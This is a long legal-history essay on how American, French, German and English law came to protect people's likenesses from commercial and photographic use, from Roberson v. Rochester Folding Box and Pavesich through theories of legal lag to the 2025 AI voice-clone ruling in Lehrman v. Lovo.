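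The Franklin Mills Company had circulated about 25,000 prints of Roberson's face under the words "Flour of the Family", and they hung in stores, warehouses and saloons. Roberson said that people who recognized her had jeered, and that the shock had put her in bed under a doctor's care. She sued the mill and the Rochester Folding Box Company, which had printed the pictures, for $15,000 and an injunction. The companies filed a demurrer, arguing that the law provided no remedy even if everything she said was true. Two lower courts rejected that argument, but the New York Court of Appeals accepted it in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.* (1902) by four votes to three, with Chief Judge Alton Parker in the majority.

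Parker began with precedent and found no right to privacy in Blackstone or Kent, the standard English and American commentators, or anywhere else before Warren and Brandeis's article. He called the article clever and cited it under the wrong title, one closer to that of Godkin's essay. He reviewed the English cases on letters, lectures, etchings and portraits and found that each rested on property, contract or breach of trust. He also quoted counsel's concession in *Pollard* about pictures taken "on the sly".

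He then predicted a flood of lawsuits, some of them "bordering upon the absurd". If people could stop others from publishing their portraits, he reasoned, they could also object to written descriptions of their looks or habits. He argued that a right to be let alone would have to cover speech as well as print, and that an insult can hurt more than a picture. He also worried about the press, because the principle that would keep Roberson's face off a flour poster would also stop a leading newspaper from printing a portrait, even one "obtained upon the street by an impertinent individual with a camera".

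Parker's most interesting argument was that legislators could make an arbitrary rule where judges could not. They could, he wrote, "arbitrarily provide" that nobody might use another person's name or picture in advertising without consent. This would do no damage elsewhere, because the rule would apply "only to cases provided for by the statute". In a fuller text of the New York Court of Appeals opinion, Parker also answered the objection that English chancellors had once invented equity by following their consciences. He agreed that they had, but said settled rules had long since replaced the chancellor's personal sense of right.

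The argument is sound within limits, but it depends on the prediction about lawsuits. Judges often limit principles, and Parker did not have to choose between no right at all and a right against insults. He could have held that an advertiser who uses a private person's face to sell goods commits a wrong, and left the question of newspapers undecided. He was also reluctant to see an injury, remarking that others "would have appreciated the compliment to their beauty". He did accept that a woman whose picture appeared in an advertisement for certain medicines might sue for libel, so Elizabeth Peck, the teetotal widow in the whiskey advertisement, would have fared better with him than Roberson did.

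In his dissent, Gray drew the line that Parker said a judge could not draw. He conceded that instantaneous photography let anyone photograph people against their will, which he regarded as aggressive but "irremediable". In his view, the wrong began when someone published the prints for gain, which he thought could be more painful than a physical assault. He compared Roberson's claim to a writer's control over an unpublished letter. If her face had a value, he wrote, "the value is hers exclusively" until she gave it away. He added that everyone would concede her right if she had sat for the photograph. She had in fact sat for it, at the studio, but the companies she was suing had promised her nothing.

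### The reaction to the decision

The decision was unpopular. The New York Times ran an angry editorial, and according to Gandhi one magazine suggested that a tobacco company sell "Chief Justice" cigars with Parker's face on them. The American Law Review wrote that the ruling "shocks and wounds the ordinary sense of justice of mankind". Lawyers were more divided than the newspapers. When the Georgia judges surveyed the law journals three years later, they found some writers who agreed with Parker, some who agreed with Gray, and others who thought Parker was right about the law but regretted it.

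Judge Denis O'Brien, who had voted with Parker, took the unusual step of defending the decision in the Columbia Law Review five months later. Kornstein quotes him as writing that any right to privacy in such cases was "something that cannot be regulated by law". O'Brien asked whether regulating such advertisements would do more harm than good, and he expected lawsuits to multiply. He thought people who wanted a new law should go to the legislature, but this conflicts with his claim that the law cannot regulate the matter. He also thought it degrading to apply rules made for land and goods to a woman's beauty, although the woman in this case had already had her picture used to sell flour.

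In 1904 Parker resigned to run for president as the Democratic candidate and complained about photographers who followed him and his family. He reserved the right to put his hands in his pockets without fear of "some fellow with a camera". In an open letter on the front page of the New York Times, Roberson, by then 21, told him that "you have no such right as that which you assert" and cited his own opinion as authority. New York had already changed its law, but the new law would probably not have helped Parker, because the newspapers wanted his picture for news.

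### The statute of 1903

New York's legislature passed a statute at its next session. Judge Willard Bartlett, in the New York Court of Appeals' *Rhodes v. Sperry Hutchinson Co* (1908), had little doubt that Parker's suggestion had prompted it, and the wording supports his view. The act closely follows Parker's sentence about names, pictures and advertising, but adds trade, a requirement that consent be in writing, and criminal liability. The state's Civil Rights Law now contains the act's two short operative parts, numbered 50 and 51. Legislators have left the criminal provision, section 50, as it was in 1903, according to the law firm Herrick's *A Historical Retrospective on New York's Right of Privacy Law*.

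| Element of the act | Practical effect |
|---|---|
| Any "person, firm or corporation" | A claimant can pursue the printer as well as the advertiser |
| "uses" | Taking a picture, or keeping one, is no offence |
| For advertising or "for the purposes of trade" | The use has to be commercial |
| A "name, portrait or picture" | A false endorsement counts even without a photograph, but the act did not mention voices |
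| Of a "living person" | Families like the Schuylers get nothing |
| Without written consent beforehand | Oral permission and later approval do not count |
| From a parent or guardian, if the subject is a minor | An advertiser could not have relied on Roberson's own signature when she was 17 |
| "misdemeanor" (section 50) | The state can prosecute the user for a minor crime |
| Private lawsuit (section 51) | The subject can seek an injunction and damages |

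Defendants soon tested the act's requirement of written consent. In an early case that came before Justice Ingraham, a defendant pleaded that the woman in a photograph had orally agreed to its use and had waived her rights under the act. The trial court rejected the defence. Legislators have since expanded section 51 to cover a person's voice as well, so it now bears on AI voice clones.

Aida Rhodes sued the Sperry and Hutchinson Company under the act for using her portrait in its advertising without her written consent. She won an injunction and damages, and the company argued that the act was unconstitutional because it took away liberty and property without due process of law. Bartlett replied that the act left people free to use their own portraits, and that the public had no inherent right to use anybody else's. He compared the requirement of written consent to the old rule that certain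 sales contracts must be in writing. He added that legislators could create claims unknown to the common law, as they had for the families of people killed through another's fault, and that no one doubted the validity of those laws.

Owners of old photographs had a stronger complaint, since they had bought the pictures when *Roberson* allowed their use in advertising. Bartlett answered it by holding that the act did not apply to pictures that someone other than the sitter already owned when it took effect. This saved the statute, but it apparently left Franklin Mills free to go on using the prints it already owned of Roberson, whose case had led to the law.

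Every other judge agreed with Bartlett, including Gray, Haight and Edward Bartlett, who had voted for Roberson, and Cullen and Werner, who had voted against her. These judges had disagreed about whether the court should create the rule, but they all enforced it once the legislature had enacted it. That is good evidence for Parker's view that a statute was less disruptive than a court ruling.

The company then appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court. In *Sperry & Hutchinson Co. v. Rhodes* (1911), Justice Holmes rejected the appeal in two paragraphs. He reasoned that Rhodes's photograph was taken after the act, so the company had acquired property "under a law that limited the uses to be made of it" and had lost nothing. The company also objected that the act treated older and newer photographs differently, but Holmes answered that every new statute has to start on some date.

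### Georgia recognizes a right

In Atlanta, an artist named Paolo Pavesich found his picture in the Atlanta Constitution, next to one of a sickly, badly dressed man. According to the text under his picture, Pavesich had bought life insurance from the New England Mutual Life Insurance Company and was enjoying the dividends. The other man had supposedly bought none and regretted it. Pavesich had never held a policy with the company. As in Roberson's case, the advertisement used an existing negative, which the company's agent had obtained from a photographer named Adams. Pavesich sued the company, the agent and Adams for $25,000, claiming libel and a breach of his right to privacy.

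The trial judge dismissed the suit, but on 3 March 1905 the Supreme Court of Georgia unanimously revived it. Allen's *Natural Law, Slavery, and the Right to Privacy Tort* (2012) identifies this as the first decision by a state high court to recognize a separate privacy tort in the common law. The judges could have ruled for Pavesich without recognizing that tort, because they also upheld his libel claim on the ground that friends who knew he had no insurance would have taken him for a liar.

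Justice Andrew Cobb, who wrote the opinion, accepted nearly everything Parker had said about the precedents. No judge before 1890 had rested a decision on a right to privacy, and the commentators had not named one. But Cobb disagreed with Parker's conclusion. He wrote that judges could not provide a remedy in a case that was new in principle, but had to when only the facts were new and a recognized principle covered them. He thought earlier judges had avoided the obvious by stretching property and contract law to fit cases that were really about privacy, and that Parker had unconsciously yielded to the same professional caution.

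The weak part of Cobb's opinion is its claim to rest on a recognized principle. He found that principle in natural law, in "the instincts of nature", and in Blackstone's rights to personal security and liberty. He argued that a free person may choose a public life or a private one, so nobody may force publicity on another. He cited older rules against eavesdroppers, noisy neighbours and unreasonable searches, and a Roman rule that made it a wrong to follow a respectable woman about. Those rules show that the law protected people's peace as well as their money, but they concern intrusion, and none of them involved a picture. Cobb also relied on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which restrains governments and does little to establish what an insurance agent owes an artist. Hadley would have called this a new principle, with some justification.

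Cobb was more persuasive on the practical objections. Parker feared that judges could not say where privacy ended. Cobb answered that judges and juries face hard cases under every right, and that these are no reason to refuse a remedy in an easy case. He added that people without a legal remedy might avenge themselves, as Reginald Vanderbilt had done with his horsewhip.

Cobb also set fairly precise limits on the right to privacy. People can waive it, expressly or by their conduct, but only for the purpose they agreed to. Candidates for office give up privacy in matters that bear on their fitness. Freedom of speech and of the press takes priority where the public has a legitimate interest. That freedom did not cover the insurance advertisement, because the Georgia constitution protected a person's right to publish "sentiments", and Cobb saw no sentiment in it. He compared a person whose face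 an advertiser was using to a slave in the service of "a merciless master". The comparison is extravagant for a newspaper advertisement, and especially jarring in Georgia forty years after emancipation.

New York continued to leave the right to privacy to its legislature, and Georgia to its courts. Kornstein notes that the New York Court of Appeals has never overruled *Roberson*, advised in 1993 that a right to privacy is "best left to the Legislature", and held in 2000 that New York has no such right at common law. The legislature has rejected bills to widen the statute into a general privacy tort. In Georgia, Justice Head observed in 1956 that no statute defined the right, which still rested on *Pavesich*.

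### Three pictures under two rules

New York's narrow rule could protect a person shown in an advertisement better than Georgia's broad one. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a customer whether he may print her portrait on a handbill, and she agrees aloud but later regrets it and sues. She wins in New York because she signed nothing, but loses in Georgia because her spoken consent waived her right for that purpose. If she never gave permission, she wins in both states, and in Georgia she does not have to prove that the advertisement cost her money.

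A news photograph is a harder case. Suppose a newspaper reports a fire and prints an accurate picture of the private citizen whose shop burned down. In New York he has no common-law claim, so he must argue that a newspaper sold for money uses his picture "for the purposes of trade". The act's wording allows that reading, but Bartlett described the act in *Rhodes* as aimed at advertisements and trade notices, and on that view the shopkeeper loses.

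Editors had more to worry about in Georgia. Cobb allowed newspapers to print the truth about matters of public interest, but he did not decide whether they could also print a good likeness of a person in the story. He suspected that they could not, and thought that a written description might be lawful where a photograph was not. He was not even prepared to hold that a man who ran for office let everyone print his picture. An editor would have had to risk a lawsuit to learn the answer, and Parker had warned about this kind of uncertainty.

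In the last case, an amateur again photographs a woman in the street, but now he sells prints of her in a shop. Neither Roberson nor Pavesich had faced this, because both their portraits came from studio photographers. In New York, the statute's wording favors her, since selling someone's picture is a trade in it. The seller would answer that the act was meant to stop people from using faces to promote other goods, and that he is selling only the picture itself. She would probably win in Georgia too. Cobb's ruling there covered only advertisements, but he adopted Gray's reasoning, and Gray had condemned any publication of prints for gain. If the photographer kept the prints in an album, she would have no claim under New York's statute, and in Georgia she would have to overcome Gray's concession that the law could do nothing about the taking of the picture.

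## Legal lag: what it measures and how long it was

A legal lag is the time between a stated event in a technology's spread and a stated legal response. New York's legislature answered *Roberson* in less than a year, while Minnesota's highest court did not accept a right to privacy until 1998, so the camera can be cited as evidence that law adapts quickly to new technology or that it trails far behind. A lag means very little unless both events are given, because the choice of events can turn nine months into more than a century.

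### Counting from the first Kodak

The sale of the first Kodak in 1888 is the natural starting point for measuring the lag. The earliest responses came from Boston, New York and Georgia, and the latest from states whose courts had never had to decide whether to recognize a right to privacy. In *Lake v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc* (1998), two young women left five rolls of holiday film at a Wal-Mart photo lab in Dilworth, Minnesota, and one picture showed them naked in a shower. The lab returned the film with a note that it had not printed one or more pictures because of their "nature". Months later a friend told them that a Wal-Mart employee had shown her a copy. The lower courts dismissed their suit because Minnesota had no privacy tort, and the state's supreme court revived it.

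Wyoming took longer still. In *Howard v. Aspen Way Enterprises, Inc* (2017), three customers of a rent-to-own store in Casper alleged that the store had secretly installed software on their leased computers that could locate the machines, switch on their webcams and record keystrokes. The Supreme Court of Wyoming let the customers sue for intrusion, the tort of prying into someone's private affairs, which does not require the intruder to publish anything. North Dakota has so far refused either to accept or to reject a common-law right to privacy, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *North Dakota*.

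| Legal response | Year | Years after the first Kodak |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and Brandeis propose the right in *The Right to Privacy* | 1890 | 2 |
| California bans publishing portraits without consent (repealed in 1915) | 1899 | 11 |
| New York passes the first lasting statute | 1903 | 15 |
| Georgia's is the first state high court to accept the right | 1905 | 17 |
| Minnesota's high court accepts it in *Lake v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc* | 1998 | 110 |
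| Wyoming's high court accepts it in *Howard v. Aspen Way Enterprises, Inc* | 2017 | 129 |
| North Dakota's high court has not decided | | 138 so far |

The lag is shortest when measured from *Roberson*, which the New York Court of Appeals decided in June 1902. The legislature enacted its statute in April 1903, about nine months later. The act took effect in September, fourteen months after the decision, so it did not yet protect people whose faces advertisers used that summer.

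Other starting events also change the lags in the table. New York acted only three years after the one-dollar Brownie went on sale in 1900. But the pictures of Roberson and Pavesich were studio portraits, not snapshots, and the new practice that hurt them was the use of photographs in advertisements, which took off around 1900. Measured from then, New York's lag was a few years at most. The Wyoming figure is too long because it counts from the Kodak of 1888, while the Casper customers were watched at home through webcams. Consumer webcams went on sale in the mid-1990s, so a fairer lag for that case is a little over twenty years.

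Which legal response to count is just as debatable. Warren and Brandeis made the first full case for a right to privacy, but Jameson had wondered about a "natural copyright" in one's own features in 1869, nineteen years before the first Kodak. California's ban can reasonably be called the first statute. It covered handbills and posters as well as newspapers, so its wording would have protected a Californian in Roberson's position. Richards and Solove (2010), in *Prosser's Privacy Law*, call it short-lived and ineffective, though it remained law for sixteen years.

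Minnesota's 110 years is the most misleading number in the table, because the state had a weaker remedy two years after the Kodak. In *Moore v. Rugg* (1890), the court that would recognize a privacy tort in 1998 allowed a customer to sue a photographer who gave away an extra print of her. The Wal-Mart employee did much the same thing a century later. A contract claim might have brought the two women in that case only token damages, which is a good reason to want a privacy tort. Still, any comparison between the camera's lag and the time legislators have taken over AI should use remedies of similar strength.

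### How the right spread from state to state

Roy Moreland, a Kentucky law professor, made an early count of the states that recognized the right of privacy. Moreland (1931), in *The Right of Privacy To-Day*, found that judges had accepted it in Georgia, Kentucky, Missouri, Kansas and Louisiana, and had refused it in Michigan, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. Most states had never ruled on it. Later counts appeared in William Prosser's textbook on torts, which American lawyers relied on for decades. The Chicago law professor Harry Kalven (1966), in *Privacy in Tort Law*, reports that Prosser's list grew from eight states in the 1941 edition to thirty-one in the 1964 edition.

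| Date | States recognizing the right | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 1931 | 5 by court decision | Moreland |
| 1940 | 12 by court decision, 2 by statute | Richards and Solove |
| 1941 | 8 | Prosser, cited by Kalven |
| 1964 | 31 | Prosser, cited by Kalven |
| July 1998 | 47, or 48 with Minnesota | *Lake v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc* |
| 2015 | 46 for intrusion alone | Survey by Eli Meltz, reprinted in *Howard v. Aspen Way Enterprises, Inc* |

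The figures for 1940 and 1941 can both be right only if the two lists used different tests, and Illinois suggests that they did. It is on the 1940 list, yet Kalven credits a 1952 decision about a dog food advertisement with establishing the right there. The compilers probably disagreed about whether a lower court's ruling or a passing remark was enough to count a state. Louisiana is also doubtful. In 1905 its supreme court stopped the police from hanging an unconvicted man's photograph in the rogues' gallery and spoke of a right to be let alone, but it also said that *Roberson* and the decisions that followed it were not relevant. The count appears to fall after 1998 only because the Minnesota judges included states that accepted any kind of privacy claim, while Meltz counted only intrusion. New York and Virginia reject claims for intrusion but protect names and pictures from commercial use.

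All these counts also understate how far an early ruling could reach. In 1909 Kentucky's highest court upheld a claim by Colonel J. P. Chinn of Harrodsburg, whose picture had appeared above a forged letter praising Doan's Kidney Pills. When the maker refused to pay, a federal court in Buffalo, New York, enforced the Kentucky judgment. A company that printed one pamphlet for the whole country therefore had to consider Kentucky law even in states whose courts had rejected a right to privacy or had not ruled on it.

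### Why most states were slow and New York was fast

Judges cannot take up a question until somebody sues, and a state's highest court usually has to wait until somebody loses and appeals. According to Kalven, there had been only about 300 reported privacy cases nationwide by the 1960s, or roughly five a year since *Roberson*. A state as small as Wyoming could easily go generations without one. The cases that did come up were often unrelated to cameras. Kentucky extended its right to privacy in 1927 because a creditor had put a five-by-eight-foot sign in a show window announcing that Dr. W. R. Morgan owed $49.67 and never kept his promises to pay. The statement was true, so Morgan could not sue for libel, but the court held that the sign had violated his privacy.

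When a case did arrive, nothing obliged the judges to follow Georgia. Each state has its own common law, so a ruling in one state can persuade courts in another but doesn't bind them. By 1911 judges could cite four rulings that rejected the right to privacy and four that accepted it. Lawyers did not press the judges very hard either. Richards and Solove describe the right on its fiftieth anniversary as a "doctrinal backwater". They found no mention of a privacy tort in a student's notes from Prosser's own torts class of 1938 and 1939.

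Prosser later did more than anyone to make the right easy to adopt. He sorted the cases into four torts: intrusion, publishing embarrassing private facts, putting someone in a false light, and appropriation, the use of a person's name or likeness for one's own benefit. He then wrote the four into the second *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American common law that judges use as a reference. The Wyoming court explained that it finally accepted intrusion because the *Restatement* version was long established, had majority support and came with a body of precedent. Minnesota's judges accepted three of Prosser's four torts but rejected false light because it overlapped with defamation and threatened free speech. Prosser's best-known article on privacy came out in 1960, however, so it can explain only part of the growth up to 1964.

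New York moved faster because its legislature could enact the simple rule that Parker's opinion had already worded, without waiting for a victim to win a lawsuit. The rule gave editors little reason to fight it, unlike Ellsworth's bill of 1897.

A high court's refusal to recognize the right does not usually lead to a statute so quickly, however. Rhode Island's judges rejected the right in 1909, and the legislature passed no statute until the 1970s. Nebraska's judges rejected it in 1955, and the legislature acted in 1979. The delay was more than sixty years in Rhode Island and twenty-four in Nebraska, compared with nine months in New York. Public anger over Roberson's case seems to have made much of the difference, and that anger depended on a teenage plaintiff, a poster advertising flour and an unusually tactless judge.

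The dissenting judge in the Wal-Mart case still held Parker's view. She called the alleged conduct reprehensible but wrote that the legislature should decide whether to create a new tort, and that Minnesotans were already too fond of lawsuits. If she had persuaded two judges in the majority, Minnesota's lag might have continued for decades.

### Three theories of falling behind

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" in his book *Social Change* (1922). He argued that material things, such as machines and buildings, tend to change before the customs and laws by which people adapt to them, and that people are poorly adapted to them until the customs and laws catch up. In his best-known example, factory machines had been injuring American workers in large numbers for decades before states began to pass compensation laws around 1910. The philosopher John Dewey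 similarly complained in 1927 that law and politics had adjusted to industry "only piecemeal and haltingly, with great lag" (Novak, 2022, *Willard Hurst, Technological Change, and the Transformation of American Public Law*).

Ogburn's example works because almost everyone now agrees that injured workers should be compensated. The theory needs such agreement because a delay is a failure only if the thing delayed was worth having. Kalven valued privacy highly but considered the privacy tort a mistake, because its grievances were petty and it was vague about what a claimant had to prove. On his view, Washington was right to refuse the tort in 1911, and Prosser's list of thirty-one states would show a bad idea spreading.

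David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that once the need is obvious, the technology is so embedded in daily life that change is slow and costly. The Collingridge dilemma, as writers now call it, fits the taking of photographs fairly well. By 1902 even Gray, the judge most sympathetic to Roberson, thought nothing could be done about strangers with cameras. The dilemma does not fit the advertising cases. People had foreseen the trouble since at least 1869, and New York's rule, adopted fifteen years after the Kodak, was easy to impose because it required nothing of camera owners.

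The most common phrase for legal lag in technology policy today is the "pacing problem". Larry Downes gave a popular version of the idea in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), writing that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. This explains little about the spread of the right to privacy, though it is plausible for some fields. People in Georgia and Minnesota could buy the same cameras at the same time, but Georgia's judges accepted the right ninety-three years before Minnesota's, so the speed of technological change cannot account for the difference.

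### Bennett Moses's four kinds of problem

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, objects to the metaphor of a race between law and technology. Bennett Moses (2003) points out in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that all conduct is already subject to law. Killing someone with a newly invented device is murder, and drivers of the latest cars must follow existing traffic rules. Bennett Moses (2007) adds in *Recurring Dilemmas* that the metaphor treats law and technology as two objects whose progress can be measured, and that nobody has explained why this makes sense. She also repeats Oliver Wendell Holmes's joke about a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a dispute over a butter churn because he could find no law of churns.

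She accepts that new technology often does cause legal trouble, and sorts the trouble into four kinds:

1. **A need for special laws.** People can now do something that calls for its own rule, which may ban, limit or encourage it. Railways led to safety laws for trains.
2. **Uncertainty.** Nobody can tell how an old rule applies. In 1955 an English court had to decide whether accepting a contract by telex was like accepting it by telephone or by post, which had different rules.
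3. **Rules with the wrong scope.** An old rule clearly covers the new conduct but should not, or clearly leaves it out but should cover it. American disability law protected workers who were ill, but apparently not workers whose genes made a future illness likely.
4. **Obsolete rules.** A rule rests on a fact that has stopped being true. English law once held that a landowner owned the air up to the heavens, which did no harm until people flew over the land in balloons.

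The camera raised different kinds of legal problem at different times. American copyright law was at first too narrow, because it did not cover photographs until Congress added them in 1865. In 1888 the problem was uncertainty about whether a studio could sell extra prints of a customer's portrait. The judge in *Pollard* settled this with ordinary contract law.

Warren and Brandeis described a mixture of the last two kinds in 1890. The laws of contract and confidence had relied on the sitter's cooperation, much as the rule about landowners had relied on people being unable to fly. After 1888 these laws were not obsolete in the studio, but their scope was too narrow to cover photographs taken in the street.

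*Roberson* ended the uncertainty in New York in 1902 by ruling against the victim. The statute of 1903 was a special law for advertising rather than photography, since it also covered drawn portraits and names. Georgia's judges ended the uncertainty in the victim's favor in 1905. In Minnesota's 1998 case, the conduct was not new. Photographers had been able to make an extra print for well over a century. The doubt was about whether Minnesota had a privacy tort, and a case about a forged testimonial or a sign in a shop window could have resolved it equally well. Wyoming's case did involve something new, a camera that a stranger could switch on from a distance, but the *Restatement* rule that the judges adopted already mentioned binoculars and telephone taps and needed no amendment to cover a webcam.

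In *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, Bennett Moses (2007) advises against exaggerating the part technology plays, because older law usually applies to new devices without confusion. If this is right, most of the dates in the table mark when judges and legislators settled old doubts about what people may do with images of each other, rather than when law caught up with a machine. In some states, settling those doubts took a very long time.

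Even where no legal vacuum exists, the existing rule may be a bad one. The law applied to Franklin Mills's posters of Roberson in 1902, and it allowed them. Bennett Moses leaves room for this point, since she speaks of a rate at which lawmakers clarify or amend rules that new conduct has upset. A lag is a reasonable measure of that rate as long as it starts with the conduct that caused the trouble, not merely the sale of a device.

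### The same cameras in France, Germany and England

Other countries offer a rough test of what caused the delays, because people there had the same cameras and printing presses and different law.

A French court protected a person's image thirty years before the first Kodak. The actress Rachel Félix died in January 1858, and her sister hired photographers to take a picture of her on her deathbed for the family alone. An artist, Frédérique O'Connell, made a drawing from the photograph and put it on sale. In June the civil court in Paris ordered the seizure of the drawings. It held that nobody may publish the features of a person on their deathbed without the family's consent, however famous the person was. As in *Pollard*, somebody had misused a private commission, but the French judges stated a rule that bound everyone, while North relied on the photographer's promise to his customer.

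The French response of 1858 came nineteen years after the first practical photographic process became public in 1839, and thirty years before the Kodak. If only a lasting statute counts as a response, France was slow. The press law of 1868 fined newspapers for printing facts of private life, but the freer press law of 1881 ended it. Parliament put a general right to respect for private life into the Civil Code only in 1970, sixty-seven years after New York's act.

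In Germany, a photograph of Otto von Bismarck's corpse set off the change. Within hours of the former chancellor's death on 30 July 1898, two photographers got into the house at Friedrichsruh, took a flashlight picture of the body and tried to sell it. His children sued. German law then gave people no general right in their own image, and in 1899 the highest civil court ruled for the family on the narrower ground that the men had obtained the picture by entering the house illegally. Lawyers debated the gap for several years. A statute of January 1907 then required the consent of the person shown before anyone could distribute a portrait or display it in public. For ten years after a death the relatives had to consent, whereas New York's act protected only the living. The lag was nine years from the Bismarck photograph and nineteen from the Kodak.

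England took the longest, although Warren and Brandeis had built their argument largely on English cases. In January 1990 the television actor Gorden Kaye suffered severe head injuries in a storm. A reporter and a photographer from the *Sunday Sport* entered his hospital room, took flash pictures and claimed to have interviewed him, though he was in no condition to consent. The Court of Appeal gave judgment in *Kaye v Robertson* that March, and the law reports published it in 1991. The judges found that English law had no right to privacy. They could only stop the newspaper from pretending that Kaye had consented, because that falsehood was likely to cost him money he might earn by selling his story. Lord Justice Leggatt remarked that Americans had enforced such a right for most of the century, but he thought England had ignored it for so long that only Parliament could now create it, a view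 similar to Parker's in 1902.

Parliament never passed a privacy act, but its Human Rights Act 1998 required British judges to act in line with the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees respect for private life. In *Campbell v MGN* (2004), the House of Lords ruled by three votes to two for the model Naomi Campbell, who had been secretly photographed for the *Daily Mirror* in the street outside a Narcotics Anonymous meeting. The judges extended the law of confidence to cover private information even where nobody had betrayed a trust. The ruling came 116 years after the Kodak and 14 years after Kaye's case.

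None of these disputes could have happened before the camera, but the camera cannot explain why their dates range from 1858 to 2004. Legal tradition explains some of the range. Article 1382 of the French Civil Code made anyone whose fault harmed another person pay for the harm, so French judges, unlike English judges, did not need to fit a claim into an established category of wrong. But New York and Georgia had inherited the same English common law, and their highest courts reached opposite answers three years apart. The legal historian James Whitman traces the contrast between continental Europe and America to culture, with continental Europeans seeing privacy as a matter of personal dignity and Americans seeing it mainly as freedom from the state. This fits France and Germany but does little to explain why Minnesota waited so much longer than Kansas.

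A shocking case helps, as it did for Bismarck's children and Abigail Roberson, but the photographs of Kaye also shocked people and no privacy statute followed. Whom a new rule would hurt seems to be a better guide to what legislatures will do. New York's act burdened advertisers but not newspapers, and it passed quickly and lasted. The portrait laws of California and Pennsylvania restricted the press, and both states repealed them. English privacy bills of 1961 and 1969 would have fallen mainly on newspapers, and neither became law. Germany is a partial exception, because its act did bind newspapers, but it exempted pictures from contemporary history, which covered much of what they wanted to print.

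None of this explains the English result, which was almost accidental. Governments drew up the Convention in 1950 with Europe's recent dictatorships in mind, and Parliament brought it into British law half a century later mainly to let people enforce their rights against the state in British courts.

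## Doctrinal repurposing: old rules applied to new technology

When the House of Lords ruled for Naomi Campbell in 2004, it extended the old law of confidence instead of creating a new right to privacy. Lawyers try something similar with nearly every new technology, because a victim can use an old rule without waiting for a statute.

Doctrinal repurposing means applying an existing legal rule to a technology or harm that the rule's makers did not have in mind. It differs from recognizing a new right, as the Georgia Supreme Court did in *Pavesich*, and from amending a statute.

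A legal claim is made up of elements, the separate things a claimant has to prove. For breach of contract, she must show an agreement, something given in exchange and a broken promise. Repurposing works if every element of the old rule is present in the new facts. If one is missing, a judge can reject the claim or say openly that the rule is changing. Judges are often tempted instead to read the missing element so loosely that the new facts seem to satisfy it. The judges in *Campbell* came close to this when they dropped the requirement of a relationship of trust but went on calling the claim breach of confidence. They had in substance created a new right, though it may well be better than the old law.

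The test shows where the disagreement is, but it does not settle every case, because someone still has to decide how broadly to read each element.

### Contract, libel and property in a face

Contract law easily covers a studio case such as *Pollard*, where the photographer and the customer had an agreement. It does not cover the publisher who bought George Corliss's portrait in a shop, or a passer-by with a Kodak, because neither had promised anything.

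Libel was a closer fit for Elizabeth Peck, the widow whose portrait appeared in a whiskey advertisement. She sued the Chicago Tribune, which had printed the advertisement under the heading "Nurse and Patients Praise Duffy's". Two elements of libel were in doubt. The statement might not have been about her, since the advertisement attributed the praise to a Mrs A. Schuman, and it might not have damaged her standing, since many people in Chicago saw nothing shameful in whiskey.

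She lost in the federal appeals court, although Judge Grosscup wrote in *Peck v. Tribune Co* (1907) that she "indisputably has suffered a wrong". He thought the wrong was mainly that people who recognized her would believe she had lent her face to a patent medicine. This describes the use of her picture rather than the damage to reputation that libel required.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision two years later. In *Peck v. Tribune Co*, Justice Holmes (1909) found both disputed elements. A portrait printed above a statement implies that the person pictured is making it, even if the name below belongs to somebody else, and the newspaper's confusion of the two women was no excuse. A false statement did not have to lower her in everyone's eyes. It was enough to hurt her with "an important and respectable part of the community", and many of her neighbors disapproved of drink. She was therefore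 entitled to put her case to a jury.

In the US Supreme Court's *Peck v. Tribune Co* (1909), Holmes applied libel law without distorting it, but Peck's claim depended on the product advertised. If Duffy's had sold flour, the wrong that Grosscup described would have been the same, but the libel claim would probably have failed because recommending flour would do little harm to a woman's reputation. The decision therefore helped people whose faces appeared beside something disreputable, but not someone in Abigail Roberson's position. Holmes left open whether publishing a person's likeness without permission was a wrong in itself.

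Property was the worst fit of the three. A plaintiff had to show that the law treated the thing as property, and it did not treat a face that way. Jameson's idea of a natural copyright in one's features and Judge Gray's dissent in *Roberson* both assumed that a face was property. To accept that claim, a judge had to declare that people own their faces, and some later did, calling it the right of publicity.

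### *Lehrman v. Lovo*

In 2024 two voice actors in New York, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued Lovo, which sells a subscription text-to-speech service, over copies of their voices. According to Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, the actors alleged that Lovo's people had hired them anonymously through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work. Sage received $400 for recordings in 2019 and Lehrman $1,200 in 2020. Each had asked what the recordings were for. Sage's customer said they were test scripts for radio advertisements and would stay inside the company, and Lehrman's customer promised they were for research only.

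In July 2023 the actors listened to a podcast, *Deadline Strike Talk*, and heard a narrator who sounded exactly like Lehrman. Lovo had been selling a clone of his voice as "Kyle Snow" and a clone of Sage's as "Sally Coleman". When their lawyers complained, Lovo replied that it had made both characters from the Fiverr recordings, with permission. It also said that the two were unpopular and that it had withdrawn them, which the actors disputed. Lovo described the lawsuit as an attempt to "tell a tale filled with pathos and the woes of artificial intelligence" (quoted in HHR Art Law, 2025).

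On 10 July 2025, Oetken, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, ruled on Lovo's request to dismiss the entire case. He had to assume that the actors' account was true and decide whether it satisfied the elements of each claim.

| Claim | Disputed element | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | A written agreement limiting the use of the recordings | Goes ahead, because chat messages under screen names can be enough |
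| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Use of a "voice" for advertising or trade | Goes ahead |
| New York consumer protection law | A statement likely to mislead customers | Goes ahead, over Lovo's promise to subscribers of full commercial rights |
| Copyright, for playing Sage's own recording in promotions | A license to use it that way | Goes ahead |
| Copyright, for training the software | Which of the owner's rights Lovo infringed | Dismissed, with permission to try again |
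| Copyright, for the cloned voices | Copying of the recorded sounds themselves | Dismissed |
| Federal law on false advertising | A false claim about the product that cost the actors sales | Dismissed |

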